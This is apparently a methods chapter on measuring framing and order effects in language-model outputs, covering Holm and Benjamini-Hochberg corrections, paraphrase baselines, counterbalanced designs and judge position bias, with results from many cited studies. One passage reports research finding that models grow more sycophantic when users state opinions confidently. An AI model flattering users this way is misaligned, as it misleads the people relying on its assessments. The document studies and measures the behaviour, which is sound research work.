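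Holm's method limits the chance of even one false positive. The analyst sorts $k$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. Only the results before that point are declared significant. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. The analyst compares the $j$th smallest p-value with $0.05j/k$, finds the largest p-value that does not exceed its threshold, and declares that result and all those with smaller p-values significant. For p-values of 0.004, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, only the first is significant under Holm's method, while the first three are significant under Benjamini-Hochberg. Holm's method suits a few main claims, and Benjamini-Hochberg suits a search for effects that a later study will check.

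Either correction has to cover every comparison the analyst ran. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing models, applies the correction to all pairs before it shows any results. In the naming study, two of the six comparisons between markets remained significant after Holm's correction, and both showed fewer names in the Netherlands than in the other market. Holm's method is valid however the tests are correlated, which is useful in framing studies because several frames usually share the same neutral runs.

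## Separating a framing effect from sensitivity to any rewording

A standard error measures how precisely an analyst has estimated the effect of an edit, but it can't be used to tell whether the frame or the incidental change in wording produced that effect.

### One condition, many wordings

An analyst can tell a model that a patient is female by writing "female", by changing the pronouns or by using a woman's name. These are different versions of the same condition, and their effects may differ. Let $\mu_i(c,w)$ be the expected outcome for item $i$ when wording $w$ expresses condition $c$. Treatment variation irrelevance is the assumption that

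$$\mu_i(c,w)=\mu_i(c,w')$$

for any two wordings of the same condition. Yang and colleagues take the term from a 2009 paper by Tyler VanderWeele and argue that prompt experiments often violate the assumption.

An edit to a prompt changes both the factor being studied and the incidental wording that expresses it. If the incidental wording also affects the output, the edit is a compound treatment. The effect of that particular edit is still well defined, since the analyst knows exactly which words changed. But the estimated effect of the factor, such as a patient's gender, can differ with each way of writing the edit.

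Yang and colleagues list three remedies, which they credit to VanderWeele and Miguel Hernán's work of 2013. An analyst can refine the edit until the remaining versions plausibly have the same effect, for instance by specifying that only the word "male" changes to "female". The claim then covers only that word in that position. Another remedy is to vary the wording and show that the effect is stable. An analyst who expects the effect to differ between wordings can instead estimate an average,

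$$\tau_i=\sum_w q_1(w)\,\mu_i(1,w)-\sum_w q_0(w)\,\mu_i(0,w),$$

where $q_c(w)$ is the weight given to each wording of condition $c$. Using several wordings, which also reduces the variance they contribute, makes both of these last remedies possible. The average still depends on someone's decision about which wordings count and how much.

Yang and colleagues use a version of the averaging approach. They keep the targeted edit as it is and check whether it changes the model's answers more than a meaning-preserving rewording does.

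### A paraphrase of the same size

Their method needs three prompts for each item: the original, a version with the targeted edit, and a paraphrase that changes the original about as much as the edit does. Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 paraphrase medical cases at five levels, changing from 5% to 60% of the tokens. Over that range, the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct changed its answer rose from 6% to 14% on one question and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a one-word gender swap with a complete rewrite would therefore make the swap look harmless.

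To prevent this, they calculate the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes and prompt GPT-5.2, up to 50 times, for a paraphrase that changes the same share to within half a percentage point. If no attempt comes that close, they keep the closest one that doesn't exceed the target share.

They then measure how far each edit moves the answers. The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer changes. It misses any change in probability that leaves the most likely answer in place, so they also read the model's probability for each permitted answer. If $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities before and after an edit, and $M$ is the average of the two, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is

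$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)}+\tfrac12\sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)} .$$

The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the most likely answer is still "yes", but the divergence is 0.021.

Write $p_i$ for the original prompt, $p_i'$ for the targeted edit and $p_i''$ for the paraphrase. With $d$ as the divergence, the analyst calculates

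$$\Delta_i=d(p_i,p_i')-d(p_i,p_i'')$$

for every item. A one-sided paired t-test then checks whether the average $\Delta_i$ is above zero. The flip rate is a single number for the whole dataset, so Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap instead, keeping the three prompts for each item together when they redraw items.

### What survives the comparison

The flip rates mentioned at the start, 14.9% for gender and 14.1% for paraphrase, come from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Yang and colleagues tested it on 919 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, after removing those where gender matters clinically. The difference between the two rates could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained in the same way flipped less often, but it flipped more for gender than for paraphrase (7.4% versus 6.0%, p = 0.038).

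The two results are compatible. For the smaller model, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference of roughly −2 to +3 points, which includes the larger model's 1.4 points.

The main experiment revisits MedPerturb, a dataset whose creators reported that gender and writing style influence models more than they influence human experts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct answered three yes-or-no questions about each of 100 patient descriptions, such as whether the patient could manage the problem at home. The edits to the descriptions swapped or removed the patient's gender, added expressions of uncertainty such as "maybe", or made the language more colourful with exclamations and words like "really".

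With five measures of change, this gives the 120 tests mentioned earlier. All five significant results involved colourful language and the 8B model. On the question about managing at home, colourful language produced a flip rate 17 points higher than the paraphrase did. The corrected threshold for each test was about 0.004, so chance alone would produce about 0.5 significant results in 120 tests. The five results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but they should be read as one finding, because they measure the effect of the same edit in several ways on two questions.

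The paraphrases for that edit also often changed too little of the text. Among edits that changed more than 20% of the tokens, which include nearly all the uncertain and colourful ones, only 43 of 196 paraphrases met the target. The others fell short by 27 percentage points on average, which makes it easier for an edit to have a larger effect than its paraphrase. Half of the colourful paraphrases still reached at least 97% of their targets, so the mismatch probably doesn't explain the whole 17 points.

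A weaker check compares each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged prompt. Yang and colleagues ran every prompt ten times and found that 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed an effect larger than this sampling noise. Of those 14, 12 did not exceed the paraphrase baseline. An analyst who controls only for randomness may therefore report many effects that other rewordings would match. The exact number is less certain, because the two checks use different statistics and the paraphrase test is more demanding. Yang and colleagues don't estimate how much of the drop from 14 to 2 is due to the change of baseline.

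They also tested whether the method works when the answer is obvious. In the positive control, they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The 8B model's answer flipped in 87% of cases and the 70B model's in 96%, far more than under paraphrasing. In the negative control, they asked the same question after making the patient a year older. One of the five measures was barely significant for the 8B model (p = 0.046), and the rest were not significant. The positive control is extremely easy, though, so a method could pass it and still miss every subtle effect.

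A subtler effect appears in Bias-in-Bios, a collection of professional biographies. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B whether each person was a professor or a nurse. They swapped the gendered words in 4,472 biographies, half about men and half about women. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 in both models, multiplying the odds by about 0.6. The answer seldom changed because the log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20 and were usually far from the point where the answer flips. For Qwen3-32B, the flip rate was only 0.7 points above the paraphrase baseline.

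The researchers found the direction of this effect with a regression that codes a swap to female as +1 and a swap to male as −1. Suppose that any gender swap moves the log-odds by $c$ because the text has changed, and that a swap to female adds $\beta$ and a swap to male subtracts it. The average change is then $c+\beta$ for swaps to female and $c-\beta$ for swaps to male. Half the difference between these averages is $\beta$, because $c$ cancels.

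### What the paraphrase test can miss

Comparing the sizes of two changes without their signs is a poor way to detect an effect with a consistent direction. Suppose a paraphrase moves the refusal rate up on some items and down on others, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 10 points. An evaluation frame causes scatter of the same size plus a rise of 2 points on every item. If the changes are normally distributed and independent, the average size of the change is 8.0 points for the paraphrase and 8.1 for the frame. With 400 items, this difference is less than half a standard error. The average signed changes are 0 and 2 points, which differ by 2.8 standard errors.

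Yang and colleagues simulate a targeted effect only as extra random scatter, never as a shift in one direction, so their simulations don't reveal this weakness. The weakness matters most for their result on DiscrimEval, a set of 70 scenarios in which a model makes a yes-or-no decision about a person. Describing the person as Black instead of white raised Llama-3.1-70B's log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of their 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from the paraphrase baseline on any of five measures.

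But none of those measures shows whether a change favours the person. If paraphrases raise the log-odds about as often as they lower them, an average rise of 1.00 could still be a real demographic effect. The researchers have the log-odds for all three prompts in each scenario, so they could test this by subtracting the paraphrase's signed change from the demographic change.

The baseline may also be too high because the paraphrases change the meaning. One patient asks about a "somewhat intense" ache in the arms after sneezing. Swapping the patient's gender changes one token, and the matched paraphrase changes "somewhat intense" to "fairly intense". A doctor might reasonably care more about the strength of the pain than about the patient's sex. A longer paraphrase of the same message adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab", which the patient never said. Yang and colleagues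 acknowledge that such changes make the test conservative. Baseline paraphrases need the same check for equivalent meaning as any other matched prompt.

A null result from only 100 items is also weak evidence. If the paraphrase flips 10% of the answers, and the two edits' flips are independent, the targeted edit would have to flip about 19 percentage points more to have an 80% chance of reaching the corrected threshold. The divergence measures are more sensitive, but they need token probabilities that many commercial providers don't supply.

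Whether the paraphrase baseline matters depends on the decision. A hospital should worry about a model that changes 14% of its diagnoses after any trivial edit, whether or not the edit involves gender. The baseline matters when someone claims that the model is especially sensitive to gender. For a directional claim, such as "evaluation frames increase refusals", the analyst should test the signed difference and use the paraphrases to judge its size.

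The rates themselves shouldn't be applied to current systems. These experiments used models ranging from GPT-2 Large to Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, and in the medical experiments the larger models were less sensitive to both kinds of edit.

### Two prompts and 3,280 responses

The voting study *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* reports a much larger effect, a rise in choices of option B from 4.3% to 68.8%. In its game, everyone chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B survive only if enough others also choose it. One prompt stresses the individual's survival and the other the group's.

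Each of the 82 models answered each prompt 20 times. Models chose option B more often in all 11 families (Claude, DeepSeek, Doubao, Gemini, GLM, GPT, Grok, Kimi, Llama, Mistral and Qwen). The increase ranged from 10 points for DeepSeek to 100 for Mistral.

However, every model received the same two texts, which differ in more than the frame. The individual version opens by saying that every living human must choose, and it states outright that anyone who chooses A will survive. The group version leaves the reader to infer that A is always safe, and only this version states that everyone will survive if most people choose B. The two versions are also not quite logically equivalent, because the individual version implies that people who choose B will survive if exactly half do so, while the group version does not cover that case.

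So the models may have chosen B because of the cooperative frame, or because some of them failed to notice that A carried no risk. Failing to notice would be a reasoning error and would need a different remedy. Adding models and runs can't separate the two explanations, because it only makes the estimate of the gap between these two texts more precise.

The researchers decided which prompt each model received, so the difference in outputs between the two texts is a causal effect, even though the paper calls itself observational and disclaims causal conclusions. But the study lacks a sample of wordings. A follow-up could use several versions of each frame, all stating that A is safe. If the gap persisted, the absence of that statement could not be the cause.

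### Many items and a predicted direction

Studies that word a frame differently for each item provide stronger evidence of a framing effect, because the quirks of individual phrases tend to average out. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) inserted politically loaded terms into otherwise matching questions on ten topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. One version of a question might mention "undocumented migrants" and the other "illegal immigrants".

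The models answered by multiple choice and in free text, and the researchers placed every answer on a five-point political scale. Because they had assigned each term to a side, they could test whether answers moved towards the side that uses it. If the models were reacting arbitrarily to wording, their answers would shift in both directions and the shifts would average out near zero. The answers of all ten models moved in the predicted direction in both formats, by 0.16 to 1.55 points. The effects remained significant when the researchers clustered by topic.

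Seven of the models had open weights (Command A, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Falcon 3 10B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Large and Qwen 3.6 27B). The others were Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-6 Luna.

The direction of the effect makes general sensitivity to any rewording an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the models are adopting the user's politics. "Illegal" and "undocumented" describe people differently, and a model could be responding to the description. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues accept this and treat the difference in meaning as part of the political signal.

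They also report that changing the term reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. These figures are harder to interpret because a reversal rate is a kind of flip rate and needs a paraphrase baseline, since any rewording might move an answer near the middle of the scale to the other side. The average for the closed models also hides a large difference between them in multiple choice, where GPT-6 Luna reversed in 20.9% of pairs and the other two in at most 0.9%.

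Another experiment embedded political premises in the questions. In its multiple-choice version, the model rates its agreement with separate statements from the two sides, and the researchers reverse the scale for one side. This creates a more serious problem, because a model that mildly agrees with everything would appear to follow the frame. A model could also agree, without contradiction, both that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy grow. The researchers describe this result as a difference in agreement, not as a pure change of political position.

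Their experiment with user biographies comes close to including its own baseline. The biographies state the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, so the effect of changing ideology can be compared with the effect of changing another detail. Among the open-weight models tested, ideology accounted for 12% to 37% of the variance that the other variables left unexplained, while no other attribute exceeded 2%. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. If the models were merely reacting to any change in a biography, ideology would not stand out so consistently.

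A frame may not have one general effect, even when it is tested on many items. *DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) compared positive and negative framings of social stereotypes, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". It tested eight open models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Mistral families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of stereotypes, measured bias was on average about twice as large under negative framing as under positive framing. On a set of open-ended prompts, however, all eight models produced harmful responses more often under positive framing. Llama-3.2-3B did so 8.8% of the time under positive framing and 3.5% under negative framing.

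The open-ended set has 52 items, each in two framings with several paraphrases, which gives 260 prompts per framing. The paraphrases reduce the influence of any one wording. But the harmful response rates of 8.8% and 3.5% amount to only about 23 and 9 responses, so a few of the 52 items could account for the difference. The example also shows that it is difficult to write equivalent framings for stereotypes, since a person can be both rational and emotional.

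In a third benchmark, models make yes-or-no decisions about people, and Lim and colleagues report that changing the frame can reverse which group a model favours. Gemma-3-12B's score for non-binary people compared with men was +0.215 log-odds under positive framing, where "yes" is the favourable answer, and −0.247 under negative framing, where "no" is favourable. Both scores mean that the model was more inclined to say "yes" about a non-binary person than about a man, and by similar amounts. The apparent reversal could therefore come from a stable tendency to say "yes" when the prompt mentions non-binary people. Llama-3.1-8B scored +0.244 and +0.299, so it favoured non-binary people under both framings.

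Questions with correct answers remove some of this ambiguity. Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025), in *More or Less Wrong*, wrote 300 arithmetic problems that compare two people's time, spending or actions. The correct answer is "more", "less" or "equal", and the framed prompts contain one of those words as a cue. For each answer $y$, they calculate

$$\mathrm{DirErr}(y)=\frac{\text{problems where the model wrongly answers } y}{\text{problems where } y \text{ is wrong}} .$$

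The three cue words appear in matching templates, so each serves as a control for the others. Sensitivity to any rewording might increase errors of every kind, but each cue mostly increased wrong answers that matched it. Wrong answers of "equal" were rare without a cue and rose to as much as 94% with one.

The results for "more" and "less" may partly reflect confusion about the direction of the comparison. The benchmark scores the second person's amount relative to the first, while its sample question asks whether Person A, the first person, spent more. Unless the rest of the prompt makes the direction clear, a model could do the arithmetic correctly and give the answer for the wrong person. This can't affect "equal", which is the same in both directions. The responses date from May 2025 and come from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small Qwen2.5 models, so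 they are weak evidence of how current models handle such problems.

### Statements, questions and the status quo

Varying a factor by degrees is another way to separate its effect from that of incidental wording. In *Ask Don't Tell*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) examined how the form of a user's message affects sycophancy. They compared questions with non-questions, and varied how certain the user sounded, whether the message used the first person, and whether it affirmed or denied a claim. They found much more sycophancy in response to non-questions. Sycophancy also rose steadily with the user's certainty and was stronger when the message used the first person.

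The steady rise is evidence of a framing effect, because if wording had only arbitrary effects, four levels of certainty would fall into the predicted order by chance once in 24 times. The contrast between statements and questions is harder to attribute to framing alone, because the request may also have changed. A user who writes "Will this plan work?" has asked for an assessment, while one who writes "I'm sure this plan will work" hasn't.

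This matters less for the remedy they tested, which was to turn the user's statement into a question before answering it. The remedy reduced sycophancy more reliably than telling the model not to be sycophantic, and developers can use it without knowing which part of the rewrite causes the reduction.

A study of climate advice by Seth Wynes and colleagues at the University of Waterloo went further towards balancing its prompts. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2026) reports that the researchers varied which of the competing policy options was already in place. One prompt asked whether to introduce a policy that would cut emissions but harm a threatened species, and its partner asked whether to repeal such a policy. A preference for or against the policy itself would cancel out across the pair, leaving the preference for the status quo.

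The study sent each of 7,548 queries to at least six models. Anthropocene Magazine reports that the models were on average 7.5 times more likely to recommend keeping the status quo. A Russian report, *Учёные обнаружили у ИИ склонность держаться за статус-кво. Даже в климатических решениях*, gives the 7.5 as a ratio of odds, not of probabilities. It also reports that in one policy scenario the models agreed with an existing plan 70% of the time and with a new one 34% of the time. The first rate is about twice the second, but the odds ratio is 4.5.

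A tendency to answer "no" is another possible explanation. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes research in which language models favoured "no" even when the question was rephrased so that "yes" meant the same thing. In the pair about introducing and repealing a policy, "no" preserves the status quo both times, so this tendency would look like status quo bias. It would not explain the gap between 70% and 34%, because agreeing keeps the existing plan in one case and adopts a new plan in the other, and a tendency to disagree would lower both rates.

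Changing a plan's status also changes more than the framing. Repealing a policy has drawbacks that declining to introduce one does not, and a sensible adviser might take them into account. Similarly, the study found that models recommended electric cars four times as often to people who said they had owned one, but previous ownership is relevant information about the user, so the two prompts are different items.

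### Running every defensible prompt

When each frame can reasonably be worded in several ways, an analyst could choose the pair of wordings that gives the most striking result. A specification curve makes that choice visible. The analyst lists every defensible version of the study, estimates the effect in each, and plots the estimates from lowest to highest. A grid below the plot shows which choices produced each estimate.

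For a framing study, the list might contain four wordings of the evaluation frame, four neutral wordings and two positions for the frame in the prompt. These give 32 comparisons, but each item needs only 16 prompts because the comparisons share them. If 30 estimates are positive and the two negative ones use the same evaluation wording, the analyst knows to examine that wording.

In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh applied the method to language models that play survey respondents. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system prompt style, temperature and number of examples. Across 600 specifications and six models, they looked for the difference between Democrats and Republicans on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies. The difference had the expected direction in 95% of specifications on two questions and in 83% on the third.

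The most influential choice depended on the topic. On gun control, framing accounted for 16% of the variance and the choice of model for 6.5%. On the other two topics, the choice of model mattered most. A researcher who checked only one topic would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which choice to vary.

Results can agree across specifications and still be inaccurate. On the questions that Crainic and colleagues consider well posed, the direction of the simulated gap between the parties was mostly the same across prompts, but the gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times as large as the one among real respondents. This is probably because all the prompts relied on models with similar faults.

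The estimates in a curve also share items and runs, so 30 positive results out of 32 are not 30 separate confirmations. To test the whole curve, the analyst can randomly swap the condition labels within items, keeping each item's runs together, recalculate all 32 estimates, and repeat this many times. The p-value for a predicted positive effect is the proportion of shuffled curves with at least 30 positive estimates.

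The specifications should be chosen as carefully as the test. Adding ten near copies of a favourable wording would raise the share of positive estimates without adding evidence. The list should also exclude any prompt that changes the request, however natural it sounds. By that standard, the voting study's group version would have to state that option A is safe before it could be paired with the individual version.

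## Estimating the effect of order

Testing the effect of order avoids many of the problems of testing wording, because an analyst can reverse two answers or shuffle a list of documents without changing a word. But something other than position can still explain a difference in output, since rearranging the parts of a prompt tends to change several of its features at once.

### What moves along with position

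In most multiple-choice prompts, the first option is also labelled A, so a preference for first place and a preference for the letter A produce the same answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes research from 2023 that identified the labels as one main cause of such preferences. Changing the labels is a partial check. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) gave models the answer options from legal exams without the questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread. The letter A therefore doesn't explain why the model avoided the first option, but this test can't distinguish avoiding the first position from avoiding the first label of any series.

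To separate the effects of label and place completely, the analyst has to print the labels out of sequence in some prompts. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) does this for pairs of texts called "Text 1" and "Text 2". It uses the original prompt, one with the labels swapped, one with the order reversed, and one with both changes. Each text appears once in every combination of label and place, so averaging over labels isolates the effect of place, and averaging over places isolates the effect of the label.

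Position also determines how far an option is from the end of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. With two options, the first is always further from the end. Putting the question before the options in half of the prompts changes what text separates the options from the answer. Longer lists show whether a model favours the beginning, the end or both. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) placed the one relevant document at five different depths among 20. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by only 2.1 percentage points across the five depths, whereas research from 2023 had found that models often missed documents in the middle.

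Some items change meaning when their parts move. "All of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list, "both A and B" refers to different options after a shuffle, and a document that begins "contrary to the previous report" needs that report before it. The analyst should find such items and rewrite or exclude them before the first run. The analyst should also check for steps in a procedure and numbers in ascending order, since shuffling them removes information as well as changing positions.

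### Swapping two answers

The simplest order experiment involves a judge model that chooses the better of two answers. Suppose a judge picks answer A 70% of the time when A comes first and 50% when A comes second. Let $\theta$ be the judge's preference for A with position balanced out, and $\beta$ the gain from coming first. Then

$$0.70=\theta+\beta,\qquad 0.50=\theta-\beta,$$

so $\theta=60\%$ and $\beta=10$ percentage points. Moving A from second place to first raises its share by twice $\beta$, or 20 points.

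An analyst who ran only the first order would conclude that A is clearly better, and one who ran only the second would conclude that the answers are equal. With many pairs of answers, the analyst averages $\theta$ and $\beta$ over the pairs, as with any other within-set difference.

Many studies report the flip rate after a swap instead of $\beta$, but it includes run noise. If the judge's choices in the two orders are independent draws, it prefers different answers in

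$$0.7\times0.5+0.3\times0.5=50\%$$

of cases. Repeating the same prompt would change the verdict in 46% of cases on average, so order is responsible for very little of the 50%. A rerun is the right yardstick here. A paraphrase baseline would measure sensitivity to new words, and a swap adds none.

*JEV versus LLMs* (2026), which repeats political science studies with models, reports both measures. A model compared pairs of statements in both orders, and the winner changed in 8.8% of pairs in the first study and 8.5% in the second. Replaying 493 identical requests changed the winner in only 1.4% of them, so most of the flips came from order. The model favoured the statement shown second by 3.6 points in the first study but had almost no lean (0.3 points) in the second. In the second study, order helped the statement shown first in some pairs and the one shown second in others, and these effects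 cancelled out. The average effect can therefore be near zero even when order changes the results for individual items.

Net leans can be very large. *BayesJudge* (2026) had three judges compare summaries in both orders. When its verdicts were inconsistent, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary 794 times and the first only once. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the second 68 times and the first 38 times, and GPT-4o-mini chose the second 273 times and the first 27 times. But the same model can lean in different directions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first answer on 21 of 29 questions, which suggests the opposite lean, though the better answers may have happened to be listed first.

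Newer judges can still have this problem. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight models that compare chatbot responses containing advertisements. Only GPT-5.4 had an estimated lean towards Version A or Version B that was indistinguishable from zero in both of the benchmark's conditions. Most of the others favoured the response shown as Version B, while Llama-4-Maverick favoured Version A.

### More than two options

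A list of $k$ options has $k!$ possible orders, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten. Running all of them balances order completely but is rarely practical.

A Latin square needs only $k$ orders and puts every option in every position exactly once. The easiest to build is the cyclic one, which moves the first option to the end each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. *BayesBench* (2026) gives a short proof that it removes position bias under one condition. Let $p_i$ be the model's probability for option $i$ without any position effect, and suppose that position $s$ adds $\delta_s$ to the probability of whatever stands there. Averaged over the $k$ orders, option $i$ receives

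$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k}(p_i+\delta_s)=p_i+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{s=1}^{k}\delta_s=p_i .$$

The last step holds because the probabilities in each order sum to 1, so the gains and losses from position sum to zero.

Averaging the choice rates from both orders removes the position effect only if a position adds the same amount whatever option stands there, which can't be true near 0% or 100%. Suppose a judge would choose A over B 90% of the time without position effects, and that coming first raises A's log-odds by 1 while coming second lowers them by 1. The judge then picks A in 96% of runs when A is first and 77% when A is second, for an average of 86%. Averaging the log-odds instead gives 90%, but only if position effects are constant on the log-odds scale.

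A cyclic square also leaves neighbours unbalanced. A stands immediately before B in three of the four orders above, and B never stands immediately before A. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) adds the reversed order, DCBA, to disrupt this pattern. But across the five orders, D comes first twice and every other option once, so positions are no longer balanced. A Williams square balances both positions and neighbours. For four options it consists of ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, in which every option immediately follows every other exactly once. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) used a Williams square to present ten therapeutic frameworks in ten orders, repeating each order three times for every case.

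| Design | Orders for four options | What it balances |
|---|---|---|
| All orders | 24 | Positions, neighbours and longer sequences |
| Random orders | Any number | Everything on average, nothing exactly |
| Cyclic Latin square | 4 | Positions |
| Williams square | 4 | Positions and immediate neighbours |

An even number of options needs $k$ orders for a Williams design, and an odd number usually needs $2k$.

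Randomizing the order is the easiest method and works well with many runs. With only 20 runs and four options, each option comes first five times on average, but the standard deviation is about two, so counts of three or seven are common. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) drew a new order for every run. Because content and position were unrelated, a model unaffected by order would have chosen each of the five positions 20% of the time. Over 29,580 answers about escalation, Claude chose the first position 22.1% of the time and the others between 18.8% and 20.0%. The first position's excess is only about two percentage points, but that is far too large to be due to chance.

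For questions with a correct answer, the analyst can move that answer through the positions and compare accuracy. Li and colleagues did this on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and reported the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions. When the models answered directly, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the gap to 5.1 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 for DeepSeek-V4 but did not change it for GPT-5.2. A version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length before answering was also less sensitive to position than the standard version.

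Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust, but there are important exceptions. On Chinese questions, GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points even with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 12.8 for the much smaller Qwen3-8B. Other material in the prompt also affects the gap. Adding five solved examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap in English from 15.3 to 56.9 points, perhaps because the examples' correct answers were unevenly spread over the letters. Chance variation slightly inflates the gap, because the difference between a maximum and a minimum can't be negative. With 1,425 questions in each of the other languages, a gap of a point or two could be chance.

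### What an average over orders can hide

Averaging over orders removes the effect of position from a score, but it doesn't make the model less sensitive to position. Suppose one judge picks A in 60% of runs whether A comes first or second, another picks it in 70% of runs when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, and a third picks it in 100% and 20%. All three average 60%, though order affects only the second and third. A judge that always picks the first answer averages 50%, as does one that rates the answers as equal. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns about this for models that keep choosing the same letter, because the balanced design makes their answers look neutral.

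Averaging also can't restore the information that a position-bound judge never used. Suppose a judge follows position in a share $\lambda$ of its comparisons and otherwise prefers A with probability $\theta$. Its balanced score is

$$\tfrac12\lambda+(1-\lambda)\theta .$$

If $\theta=80\%$ and $\lambda=50\%$, the score is 65%. A still comes out ahead, but by much less than in the judge's content-based verdicts. Comparing the scores of two pairs of answers is therefore risky if the judge relies on position more for one pair than the other.

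The analyst should therefore report the result for each order, the average position effect, and the flip rate alongside the rerun rate. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) points out that the flip rate from a cyclic square is a minimum, because an answer that stays the same across those $k$ orders could still change in another. Rankings can also be unstable even when the average position effect is small. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of a scoring rubric, and for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least bias, the top-ranked response differed between balanced and fixed orders for 21% to 38% of prompts.

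A non-significant test is not enough to show that order doesn't matter. An equivalence test asks whether the data rule out every effect larger than a limit chosen in advance, usually by checking that a 90% confidence interval lies within that limit. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) sets the limit at two percentage points of accuracy when it compares original with shuffled answers to a law school admission test. However, accuracy can hide order effects in strong models, because a model that gets everything right scores the same in any order. *Bits or permutations?* cites a July 2026 study by Tamba that could detect position bias only where baseline accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Using harder questions, or measuring the model's probability for each option, would make order effects easier to detect.

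### Crossing position with framing

A swap becomes more informative when the analyst crosses it with another factor. Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, did this for Gemma 4-e4b, a small open model from Google. The model read two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had to choose one. One document was an official guideline and the other a more recent team update. Fitch measured $e$, the log-odds of "Waterfall" over "Agile", in four prompts:

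| Prompt | First document | Second document |
|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ | Guideline: Agile | Update: Waterfall |
| $e_2$ | Update: Waterfall | Guideline: Agile |
| $e_3$ | Guideline: Waterfall | Update: Agile |
| $e_4$ | Update: Agile | Guideline: Waterfall |

Four contrasts separate the influences:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{word preference}&=(e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4)/4\\
\text{framing}&=(e_1+e_2-e_3-e_4)/4\\
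\text{position}&=(e_1-e_2-e_3+e_4)/4\\
\text{residual}&=(e_1-e_2+e_3-e_4)/4
\end{aligned}$$

"Waterfall" belongs to the update in the first two prompts and to the guideline in the last two, so the framing contrast is positive if the model favors the update. "Waterfall" comes second in $e_1$ and $e_4$, so a negative position contrast means the first document has an advantage. The residual should be near zero if the design has isolated the other three effects. Swapping the documents without swapping the words would give only $e_1$ and $e_2$, whose average mixes framing with any preference for the word "Waterfall". In a pilot without the full crossing, word preferences created an artificial swing of 1.58 on this scale.

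In the condition that Fitch considers cleanest, the average effect over 13 word pairs was +1.054 for framing (95% confidence interval 0.907 to 1.258) and −0.265 for position (−0.421 to −0.137). The residual was +0.011 and word preference was +0.003. These figures are in nats (natural log-odds), and each is a half-effect, measured from a neutral midpoint like $\beta$ in the judge example. If the model would otherwise choose each word half the time, it chooses the update's word 74% of the time when position is balanced, and the first document's word 57% of the time when framing is balanced. Moving a word from the guideline to the update multiplies its odds by $e^{2.108}$, or about eight, and moving it from second place to first multiplies them by about 1.7.

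The ratio of the framing effect to the position effect, roughly four to one, can vary with the text used. The framing effect is the difference between two particular descriptions, in which both the heading and the sentence beneath it signal the source. Weaker descriptions would presumably have less effect. When both documents also contained the phrase "is" followed by the answer, the framing effect fell to about 0.52 and the position effect to −0.205, a ratio of 2.5. Across all ten templates, the position effect always favoured the first document but ranged from −0.172 to −0.884. Even an order experiment therefore needs several versions of the surrounding text.

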